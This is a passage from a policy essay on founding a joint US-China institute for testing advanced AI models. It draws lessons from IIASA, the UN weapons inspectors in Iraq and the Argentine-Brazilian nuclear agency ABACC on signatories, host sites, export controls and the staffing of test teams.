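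The best solution is probably a non-governmental institute backed by a short written agreement between the two governments. The agreement would specify what information the staff may share and which officials can authorise exceptions, and it would commit both governments to paying their dues. The institute's scientists could then work without diplomats present and still know what was legal.

### Who could sign for each side?

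An academy or committee, called a national member organisation, represents each country at IIASA in place of its government. McDonald considers these organisations one of the institute's weak points. During the negotiations, people like Gvishiani and Zuckerman argued for their countries' interests, worked out compromises with the others and then promoted the institute at home. The founders gave little thought to who would do this after they left.

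Most of IIASA's member organisations depended on another body for their money, often a finance ministry. By 1977 IIASA had seventeen members, and 34 organisations believed they had authority over it. Britain's Royal Society regularly complained that IIASA's scientists published too little in the specialist journals the Society's fellows liked. McDonald also reports little evidence that what people learned at IIASA systematically reached policymakers in any member country. The same failure would be more serious for an AI institute than it was for IIASA, because it would defeat the institute's whole purpose.

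China and the United States currently conduct their AI talks through trade negotiators. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the delegations that met in New York on September 20. Global Times reports that China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations.

Neither man runs an agency that tests AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from June 2026, notes that the Treasury doesn't usually play a major part in AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology. The analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models can't make the decisions,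 and the people who can make the decisions don't know how to test models. It divides the work of governing advanced AI into five functions, which different bodies perform:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Individual research institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| National-security review | National Security Agency and other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
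| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury in the current talks | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry in the current talks |
| Political approval | The White House | Xi Jinping and the senior party leadership |

CAISI, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, has more expertise in evaluating advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

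In China, developers need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration to offer generative AI services to the public, a requirement with no formal equivalent in the United States. This gives the agency plenty of authority, but it specialises in online content, algorithms and data security. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, by contrast has no power over companies. It is a network of research bodies and doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do.

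The 2024 talks in Geneva suffered from this gap. MacCarthy and Schonander described the American delegation as technical experts, but Asia Society says that generalists from the White House and the diplomatic service ran the channel, and that this is the main reason it didn't survive the change of administration. If that is right, sending more engineers won't be enough. Each government also needs someone responsible for the relationship who stays in the job after an election.

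The National Academy of Sciences, which signed for the United States at IIASA, is probably the best US signatory. It could give CAISI the technical work and ask the White House for a written mandate. CAISI could sign instead, but its leadership is vulnerable to White House politics, and it would be an awkward partner because it also assesses Chinese models, and those assessments sometimes become political.

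CnAISDA could sign for China if Beijing chose one of CnAISDA's members to run the tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a plausible choice, since it has published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a poor choice because the United States put it on an export blacklist in 2025. The mandate should come from the party commission that supervises the Cyberspace Administration, since the foreign ministry can't give orders to the other agencies involved.

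Each signatory would need its own budget, so that a finance ministry couldn't quietly take charge. Each government should also name a senior official who must reply in writing to the institute's findings. This wouldn't force anyone to act on the findings, but it would at least keep the reports from being ignored.

### Two members or many?

A two-member institute would be easier to set up. Fewer people would see sensitive results, and the founders wouldn't have to argue about whom to invite, as IIASA's founders did. The Americans insisted on Japan, Zuckerman asked why Canada and Australia shouldn't join too, and the group then had to find more Eastern members to keep the balance.

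Bundy included other countries anyway, for both prestige and stability. McDonald thinks he was right about stability. IIASA got through seven years in the 1980s without White House support, which would have been much less likely if the superpowers had been its only members. An institute with only two equal members would also lose half its money if one stopped paying, compared with a third or less under IIASA's formula.

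This is only one case, and IIASA was less multilateral than its membership suggests. The Soviets wanted it administered so that they and the Americans would make the important decisions. McDonald also says that IIASA may have benefited from the two superpowers' dominance, and that it had to deal with more diverse interests after the Cold War. Adding members can make an institute harder to run, even though it also makes the institute harder to shut down.

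Another option is to begin with America's allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency grown out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. It would start with evaluations and later monitor countries' compliance and inspect data centres. A second agreement would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their AI regulation, which would give them a strong reason to cooperate.

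That is a poor way to create a neutral institute, though it might work for an inspectorate. China would be joining under pressure, and its rival's allies would already have written the rules. The people at the Sussex meeting faced a similar choice when the Soviets did not come. According to Raiffa, they discussed starting an institute without the Soviets and concluded that nobody would take it seriously.

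China might also try to use chips as a bargaining point. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they would join IIASA only if it was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports, but they let the matter drop when the Americans ignored the hint. If China asks for a similar exemption, American negotiators should be ready to refuse without ending the talks.

The United States and China should start on their own with the paired experiment described earlier, in which each country's testers examine the same two models, because it needs no charter or other members. Even the experiment would need political backing that may not exist yet. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

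If the experiment went well, the two governments could found a permanent institute with about six other countries. Each should have its own testers, since a member without any could vote on the results but couldn't check them. Britain, Japan and Singapore would qualify. Suitable countries closer to China would be harder to find, so the membership might look more Western than Beijing would like, and China would join only if it had a veto.

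## Where should it be?

IIASA's founders took five years to reach their only real vote, which was on where to put the institute. They chose the site for different reasons from the ones they had spent most of that time discussing.

### How IIASA ended up outside Vienna

In June 1966, according to McDonald, a group of American officials led by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, proposed an East-West foundation or university in Austria or Eastern Europe. But people in Western capitals told Bundy's team that Vienna and other neutral cities didn't have enough good researchers. In August 1967 Bundy asked whether the White House would object to London or Paris. It did not object, and American negotiators favoured those two cities for the next several years.

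In a 1969 questionnaire, Bundy's team asked academics it hoped to recruit whether they would consider working at the institute and how they ranked the possible locations. Vienna ranked very low. This was weak evidence, since McDonald cites only four replies and the institute had no jobs to offer yet.

Bundy and Gvishiani agreed that summer to put the institute in Britain, but by the following May the Soviets were pressing for Vienna. It was neutral, cheap and close to home, with few strikes, a rich cultural life and other international organisations nearby. The Austrian government was also offering buildings and favourable tax treatment. Raiffa remembered that Britain's chances ended when it expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. West Germany came to support Vienna in 1971, and by October only Austria and France were still competing.

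France offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau. Raiffa recalled gorgeous historical rooms where the French would not allow blackboards, computers or a library. Early in 1972 France withdrew the offer because the estimated renovation cost kept rising. It later proposed a new building in Lyon or Marseille. Austria offered a "dilapidated schloss" at Laxenburg, outside Vienna.

Laxenburg won because of money and tax law. Austrian funds made it much cheaper, and Austria could exempt the institute from taxes and customs duties without a treaty. France needed a treaty to do the same, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one while an East German organisation was among the founders. According to Raiffa, France suggested that Poland and Italy sign a treaty and let the others benefit from it. The United States agreed, but West Germany refused until France offered it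 better terms in unrelated trade talks.

Raiffa thought France had won and started studying French. He may have been wasting his time. McDonald found that Gvishiani and Handler had been close to agreeing on Vienna since March, and had kept quiet so that France would go on bidding. A divided vote in London on September 6, 1972, chose Laxenburg. (Raiffa placed the vote in October, but McDonald relies on a note of the meeting from the following day.)

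The National Academy of Sciences had also surveyed American scientists around this time. France and Austria came out nearly even, but many of the scientists who preferred France would not accept Austria as a second choice. Raiffa attributed this to a perception of anti-Semitism in Austria, which worried Jewish scientists in particular. He still considered Austria clearly the right choice, and said that by 1975 the institute had a "sparkling array of talent". The founders of an AI institute shouldn't give much weight to a survey about location until they can offer actual jobs, but they should take it seriously if researchers say they would feel unsafe somewhere.

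They should also get the host's promises in writing, especially those on electricity and visas, which an AI institute could not operate without. Austria offered Raiffa an apartment in the palace, then discovered that the education ministry controlled the building. Austria offered tennis courts, a swimming pool and a sauna instead, but backed out when Austrian universities asked why they weren't getting any.

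### What an AI institute would need from its host

The host country would have to let in both Americans and Chinese, quickly and for long stays. If a developer gives the institute a model for 30 days, a tester who waits six weeks for a visa will miss the whole test. The host should therefore promise a visa decision within a few days for anyone the director appoints, and promise not to cancel visas because of a quarrel with the person's government.

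Staff would need legal immunity for their official work. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of American prosecutors. Within days, China detained two Canadians. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Switzerland and Austria, so a Chinese tester accused by American prosecutors of breaking export law would risk arrest in any of them. The premises would need protection too, because a developer that disliked the institute's results might otherwise persuade a local court to seize the institute's computers.

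Tax and customs privileges like those Austria gave IIASA wouldn't cover any of this. But the United States and China recognise each other, so the problem that ruined France's bid needn't arise. The host could join the written agreement between the two governments that would back the institute.

Computing power is a fairly small obstacle, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If each chip holds 180 gigabytes, one copy of the model needs 12 chips, which fit in two standard eight-chip servers. Running 100 copies at once would take 200 servers and, at about 14 kilowatts each, 2.8 megawatts of electricity before cooling. Any rich city could supply that much electricity, but getting permission to buy the chips is harder.

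The host's intelligence ties would rule out some otherwise good cities. Britain shares intelligence very closely with the United States, which counts against London, and Shanghai, the seat of WAICO, is in China, one of the rivals. No host will be entirely free of such ties. Switzerland is neutral, but Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments for decades, as Chinese officials will know. The best the founders can hope for is a host that neither government expects to pass the institute's secrets to the other.

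### American law inside the building

The host country can exempt the institute from its own laws, but not from American or Chinese ones. The United States and China both control exports of AI technology, and their rules would still apply to chips, models and people brought to an institute in Vienna.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. American rules also cover re-exports, which are shipments of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. An institute that legally bought chips for use in Austria could therefore need US permission to send some of them to an office in Beijing.

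IIASA had similar trouble with much less powerful computers. The Soviets' hint about the embargo on computer exports came to nothing, but American controls still applied to the institute's equipment. McDonald's account suggests that it took until about 1989, seventeen years after the founding, to clarify the export and re-export restrictions. IIASA also adopted new procedures to satisfy the US government. An AI institute should settle which restrictions apply to its equipment before it buys any.

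Moving the institute to neutral ground does not remove export restrictions based on nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if both people are in an office in California.

On June 12, 2026, the US government applied these ideas to finished AI models when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government didn't publish the letter at the time, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal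 and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was still considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, but Lutnick acted as if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Office of Representative Liccardo's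 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export controls.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explicitly included deemed exports. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

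So the June letter no longer stops a Chinese tester from using either model, but the government hasn't given up the power it claimed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One official's letter could therefore shut the institute's Chinese staff out of an American model in the middle of a test, and if the Americans carried on alone, their results would no longer be joint.

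The June 26 exemption is a useful precedent because it cleared named organisations together with their foreign employees. The institute should ask for the same treatment in writing, with a notice period before anyone can revoke it. This would be a big request, because the partners Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the regulation Lutnick cited is meant to guard against Chinese military intelligence, among other dangers.

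### Chinese law inside the building

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies can't export, and restricted ones, which they can export only with a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry revised the catalogue in July 2025 under the country's foreign trade law, through a joint notice, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed a much larger revision, Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI.

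The prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for defence, critical information infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An institute shouldn't want to test those. The restricted group matters more. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that it could include models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over that size, although the draft doesn't name any models.

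The draft covers putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but not letting foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

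Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft list came out. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. Public consultation closed on November 15, and the list still appears to be a draft.

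The American order in June restricted access according to who was using the model, while the Chinese draft does so according to where the model is running. Suppose the institute is in Geneva and wants to test an unreleased Chinese model with 2 trillion parameters. An American there could send it questions over the internet without a Chinese export licence, but the developer would need one to install the model on the institute's servers. If Washington issued another order like the one in June, covering an American model, a Chinese tester would need the same licence to use that model in Geneva as in California.

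A good site therefore can't solve the American half of the problem. Location matters somewhat for the Chinese half, because testing a model inside China wouldn't involve deploying it overseas. The exception for remote use may not last. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Singapore, Geneva, Vienna or two sites

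The three cities are the obvious neutral candidates. The alternative is a pair of matching sites, one in the United States and one in China, with each side's testers visiting the other's. The Joint Verification Experiment worked this way.

| | Singapore | Geneva | Vienna | Two matching sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | Short visits visa-free for both nationalities; work passes for longer stays | Chinese staff need visas even for short visits | Same as Geneva | Each rival decides whether to admit the other's testers |
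| Immunity | Existing law is mainly for bodies with member governments | Well-established law and long experience as a host | Gave IIASA tax and customs privileges without a treaty; would have to give more | Each rival must protect the other's staff |
| Computing | Enough for testing, though land and power are scarce | Enough for testing | Enough for testing | Best American chips hard to get at the Chinese site |
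| Intelligence ties | Close military partner of the United States, but not a treaty ally | Neutral, with the Crypto AG affair in its past | Neutral, but full of spies | No neutral ground |
| American export law | Covers controlled chips, models and Chinese staff | Same | Same | Same, and stricter for chips sent to China |
| Chinese draft controls | Licence needed to install restricted models | Same | Same | No overseas deployment if Chinese models stay in China |

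All three neutral hosts have taken an interest in AI, but Singapore's record is the closest to what a joint institute would do. Singapore has its own AI safety institute, which belongs to the International Network. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to write the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research.

Geneva's strength is diplomacy. It hosted the 2024 talks between American and Chinese officials, and a United Nations agency holds its annual AI for Good summit there. The UN General Assembly also chose the city for the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Austria has concentrated on autonomous weapons, leading work on a UN resolution in 2023 and holding a large international conference in Vienna the next year.

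Vienna's great advantage in 1972 was that it could offer privileges without a treaty, which matters much less now. It still hosts useful organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lent IIASA temporary space and staff when IIASA was new. The agency's experience of inspections could help an AI institute if governments ever asked it to verify compliance with a limit. But Austria is in the European Union, so EU rules on AI and exports would apply there unless someone negotiated exemptions.

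Two matching sites would work best for models that their owners won't let out of the country. Each developer could keep its model on machines it trusts while visitors watch the test. As a permanent home, though, two sites would be expensive and fragile. Either government could stop the work by refusing a few visas, and after the Meng case neither side's staff would feel entirely safe. The two halves would probably also turn into separate American and Chinese institutes whose staff occasionally visited each other.

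Singapore looks like the best place for a permanent headquarters, because it has experienced testers and both Americans and Chinese can visit easily. The staff there could develop methods and test models that anyone can download. They would travel to the United States or China to test models that can't leave those countries, unless remote methods proved good enough. Singapore has two weaknesses as a host. Immunity would probably require a special law or agreement, and Beijing might object to the country's military ties with Washington. If it did, Geneva would be a good second choice.

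The founders don't need to choose a site yet, because the paired experiment would fit in a few borrowed rooms in each country. The two governments could ask Singapore and Switzerland for written offers covering premises, visas, immunity and electricity. They should keep both countries as candidates until the end, as Gvishiani and Handler did with France and Austria.

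## Who should work there, and who should choose them?

The paired experiment could borrow testers from existing teams in each country, but a permanent institute would need its own staff, and neither government would believe results from people the other had picked. IIASA let its director choose the scientists but reserved a few places for members' nominees. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq were at first on loan from governments, and the UN later replaced them with its own employees. Argentina and Brazil send their own nuclear experts to inspect each other's plants.

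### IIASA's nominee lists

The Soviets and Eastern Europeans wanted national hiring quotas and a strong say for each national organisation in who came from its country. The Western negotiators wanted the director to do all the hiring, and they mostly got this in the 1972 charter. According to McDonald, the charter kept only two limits. Two thirds of the research scholars had to come from countries with member organisations, and each member had the right to at least one scholar "selected from among its nominees". The Soviets had also wanted some control over who led research projects. McDonald thinks they gave this up because Gvishiani had come to trust Raiffa.

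The rule about nominees is better than an ordinary quota because it guarantees each member a place without letting the member decide who fills it. In an AI institute with eight members and 60 scientists, the rule would reserve eight places, and the director could still turn down any particular nominee.

IIASA still had trouble with it. After about six months of argument, Raiffa agreed to recruit Soviet scientists only from lists that the Soviet organisation gave him. If he wanted nobody on a list, the Soviets could add names. For her history of IIASA, *The Power of Systems* (2016), Eglė Rindzevičiūtė interviewed former staff and found constant complaints in the archives about poorly qualified Soviet scholars in the early years. Raiffa's solution was to talk informally with Gvishiani, for instance on walks in the woods, and mention the people he wanted. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but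 some of the names later appeared on the official lists.

By the end of Raiffa's term in 1975, the restricted list was gone, and he and his successor, Roger Levien, began asking for specific people. McDonald says governments had also learned that weak candidates didn't last and brought little knowledge home. The heads of Soviet institutes still disliked losing their best scientists, so Levien invited institute directors to Laxenburg to see what they might gain. This helped somewhat, but Rindzevičiūtė reports that in the early 1980s IIASA's managers were still complaining that too many Soviet scientists were narrow specialists with poor English.

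Raiffa gave every researcher a fixed-term contract. He doubted that good Western researchers would come permanently, and permanent jobs for them would have meant matching jobs for Eastern researchers whose abilities he couldn't yet judge. The Soviets wanted a minimum of two years, but Gvishiani accepted shorter terms after several Soviet appointments went disastrously. Levien, in *Science Diplomacy*, describes the resulting policy as fixed short terms "with selective extension".

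An AI institute should also hire testers on short contracts, since their skills go out of date quickly. But a tester who hopes to join OpenAI or a Chinese ministry next year has a reason to go easy on it this year. The institute could reduce the temptation by barring testers from working for any developer whose models they had tested, perhaps for a year after they leave, and paying them for that year.

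IIASA also paid everyone on a single scale, based on salaries in France, Italy and West Germany. The pay was more than British or Eastern European scientists earned at home, but less than Americans did. The National Academy of Sciences therefore used government money to top up some American salaries, and West Germany and Japan had similar schemes.

Soviet scientists had to hand over much of their pay. One told Rindzevičiūtė that about half his salary went to the Soviet embassy every month. Another remembered earning about $5,000 and giving up around 70% of it. Western colleagues recalled that the Soviets almost never joined them for skiing or at restaurants. The single pay scale therefore didn't give scientists equal incomes, because governments added to some salaries and took from others.

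### From borrowed inspectors to UN employees

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991, after the Gulf War. Resolution 687, which created it, didn't specify who should employ its staff. Governments lent and paid for almost all of them. This brought in experienced people quickly, and the first team was in Iraq within two months.

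It was also likely to lose the trust of the country being inspected. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American influence. Iraq accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence and banned American inspectors for a time. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

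That December, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution and UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) both required staff to be suitably qualified, to come from the "broadest possible geographical base" and to count as international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC's chairman appointed the staff, and the plan let him accept experts paid by someone else only in special circumstances. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says the change was partly meant to keep national intelligence agents out of the teams.

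UNMOVIC was separate from governments in practice, and didn't have to tell Britain whom it hired. In October 2002, Mike O'Brien, a Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware".

But UNMOVIC probably lost a lot of expertise because of the change. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained could apply for the new jobs, but had to compete with everyone else. The Arms Control Association reported that the Security Council had removed wording from its draft resolution that explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to hire them. It also reported worries that the new inspectors would be worse at spotting inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations. The new terms of employment don't explain the whole loss, though, because inspections had stopped in December 1998 and some staff would have left anyway.

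UNMOVIC made up for this by training specialists and keeping a roster of them, whom it could call up on short UN contracts. It had time to do this because its inspectors didn't enter Iraq until November 2002, almost three years after the resolution. An AI institute that lost two thirds of its testers and took that long to replace them would miss several generations of models.

UNMOVIC's new staffing rules answered Iraq's complaint about American influence, but they gave the United States no particular reason to accept a result it didn't like. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and American investigators later concluded that there had been none. A joint AI institute staffed entirely by neutral civil servants would have this problem with both governments, since neither would have anyone inside whom it already trusted.

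### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) avoids this problem by using openly partial inspectors. Since the early 1990s, it has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants to check that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains how Argentina and Brazil share the agency's jobs. Each country nominates inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs the agency, and its top two officials, one from each country, swap posts every year. The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. ABACC's published figures for 2025 list 98 inspectors, 119 inspections and 75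 facilities under its safeguards.

Inspection takes up little of each inspector's year. In 2024 ABACC called on 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors, who spent 387 inspector-days in Brazil, or about 14 days each. It called on 27 of its 53 Brazilian inspectors, who spent 156 inspector-days in Argentina, or about six days each.

An inspector from the other country has a strong motive to inspect carefully, and one who works at a similar plant knows where to look. The results are also easier to believe at home, because Brazil hears about Argentina's uranium from Brazilians. However, the inspectors might exaggerate, or the two governments might agree to overlook each other's violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guards against both risks by inspecting jointly with ABACC.

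Teams of borrowed specialists can also be clumsy. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned against relying on inspectors whom states contribute for a single crisis, because they would have uneven training and no experience of working together. ABACC uses part-time inspectors but trains them regularly. It trained 51 in 2024, and ten new Argentine inspectors took a five-day course in October 2026.

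An AI institute could adopt the same rule and have Chinese testers lead tests of American models and American testers lead tests of Chinese ones. AI testers would have more room to exaggerate than ABACC's inspectors, who mostly compare measured amounts of uranium with declared amounts. A Chinese tester could keep trying new prompts until an American model did something alarming, and report only that attempt. The lead tester should therefore have to set the procedure in advance, and a tester from the model's own country should be present and sign the log. Testers from other countries could do for the institute what the IAEA does for ABACC.

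Chinese testers could lead these tests only if the institute had secured an exemption from export orders like Lutnick's of June 12.

### The right to object

The two governments would probably also want the right to reject individual testers. The IAEA's standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons includes this right. The agency needs a country's consent to assign an inspector there, and must propose someone else if the country objects, either then or later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board, which decides what to do.

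Iran showed how easily a government can abuse its right to reject inspectors. In September 2023, after the United States and three European countries criticised it at a board meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The agency said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors in the country and included experts on uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the director general, called the move "disproportionate and unprecedented", but the agreement formally permitted it and didn't require Iran to prove that any of the inspectors had done anything wrong.

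A joint institute would be even more exposed, because it would have fewer people who could replace an expert. But its charter can't realistically ban all objections, because neither government will let in a tester it believes is an intelligence officer.

The charter could instead limit the number of objections. If China had 40 testers on the roster, for example, the United States could reject four a year without giving reasons, and each rejection would lapse after two years. The United States could then never keep out more than eight of the 40 at once. Each government should have two weeks after a nomination to object, before the tester is assigned to a model. After that, a government that wants a tester removed should have to show the director evidence of misconduct. Neither government should be able to reject a whole nationality, as Iraq did with the Americans.

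### Competing with the companies

Few people have tested the strongest AI models, and most of them work for the developers or for a few government teams and specialist firms. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), one of the largest government teams, had about 100 technical staff in 2025.

The companies also pay much more than governments do. The top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. That year, Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that such offers were for a small number of senior people. Chinese companies paid less, but DeepSeek still advertised jobs at up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, or roughly $210,000.

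A joint institute couldn't match what companies offer star researchers and shouldn't try. With a standard salary of $200,000, it could attract many Chinese researchers but would struggle to hire experienced Americans, as IIASA did. If it needed 15 people who could each earn $500,000 at a company, raising their pay to that level would cost $4.5 million a year, or about 9% of a $50 million budget. The institute could afford that, but Chinese testers would notice that their American colleagues earned two and a half times as much for the same work.

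IIASA's salary top-ups came from the scientists' own countries. At an AI institute, a government could threaten to stop paying a tester whose results it disliked. Governments should instead pay into a common fund, and the director should fix each person's salary for the whole contract. The institute should also forbid governments from taking back part of the pay, although the Soviet example suggests this would be hard to enforce. Developers shouldn't top up anyone's salary, and testers should have to sell any shares they own in AI companies.

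IIASA attracted researchers less with money than with the colleagues they would have there. Raiffa got the economist Tjalling Koopmans because the mathematician George Dantzig had promised to come. Dantzig was eager to work with Alan Manne, an energy economist. Manne would come if Koopmans was there, and he also wanted to ski. An AI institute should try to hire a few people whom other researchers want to work with before it advertises the remaining jobs. It could also offer researchers the chance to test the best American and Chinese models side by side, which no company can.

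The institute could also train some of its own staff. IIASA started a summer programme for young scientists in 1977 with ten participants, and by the late 1990s the programme took more than 50 a year. Levien used it partly to find future recruits. A similar programme would be cheap, and its students could practise on models that anyone can download.

The institute could also avoid the pay problem by borrowing people for short periods, as ABACC does. If a team of six tests a model for 30 days, the test takes 180 person-days. Nine people who each gave 20 days a year could cover it, and 36 could cover four such tests a year. They could keep their usual jobs and salaries. The institute should recruit them from universities, national testing bodies and independent evaluators rather than AI companies, because an OpenAI employee who tested an Alibaba model would be studying a competitor's product.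 Company researchers could still help to design tests.

### Permission to leave

Some of the best candidates couldn't accept a job at any salary, because their government or employer restricts their travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them, as Canada had detained Meng Wanzhou. That spring, other outlets reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

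Since 2020 the United States has used a presidential proclamation to deny visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. Since October 2022 Americans have also needed a licence to support certain advanced chip production in China. Neither rule would stop an American from testing models in Singapore, but the chip rule shows that Washington is willing to restrict the work its citizens do for Chinese organisations.

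Governments can stop their citizens from working abroad, which weakens the case for letting the director choose staff without restriction. An open competition for Chinese testers is of little use if the winner can't get a passport. If Beijing nominates the candidates, they are at least people it is prepared to let leave. Each nomination, American or Chinese, should come with written permission to travel and work at the institute for the whole contract, along with any export licences the person needs. If a government withdraws this permission early, that should count as one of its limited number of objections.

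The lists would probably favour people the government considers loyal. For some jobs this doesn't matter much. A loyal Chinese tester can still notice whether the Americans have changed a setting during a test, and Beijing is more likely to believe a tester it chose. Loyalty matters more for people who decide what the results mean.

### Where quotas help

A quota helps to build trust when it puts people where they can check the other side's work. In a test of an American model, a competent Chinese tester in the room can see which version the developer supplied, how many attempts the team allowed and whether anyone deleted an embarrassing result. Beijing gains very little from ten Chinese scientists who work elsewhere in the building and never see the test. A rule that a third of all staff must be Chinese would mostly fill posts, since it wouldn't require any of them to be present at tests.

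The quotas should therefore apply to each test team. A team of six might have two Americans, two Chinese and two people from other countries. One American and one Chinese tester would have to sign the log to confirm that the team had followed the procedure, but neither would have to agree with the conclusions. If a government failed to supply a qualified tester within a week, the director should fill the place with someone from a third country and record the reason. Otherwise a government could stop any test by refusing to send testers.

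The institute should hire the people who interpret the results through open competition. UNSCOM's small staff both carried out inspections and assessed the findings, and had little time for careful analysis. UNMOVIC gave the two jobs to separate divisions and planned to rotate staff between them, though it later admitted that this had "major shortcomings in practice". An AI institute would be wise to separate the jobs too, and let its analysts watch some of the tests so that they know how good the data is.

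Each government should nominate at least three people for every reserved place, and the director should be free to refuse them all. To help the director judge the candidates, all of them could take the same practical exam. The examiners would put several mistakes, such as a changed time limit or a missing failed attempt, into the complete records of an old test and ask the candidates to find them. Candidates who couldn't do this would be of little use as witnesses, whichever government nominated them.

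## How should it guard against spying, leaks and testing accidents?

A tester who watches a test on behalf of one government will see things that the other government or the developer wants to keep secret. IIASA avoided this problem because it had no secrets.

### IIASA's unlocked office

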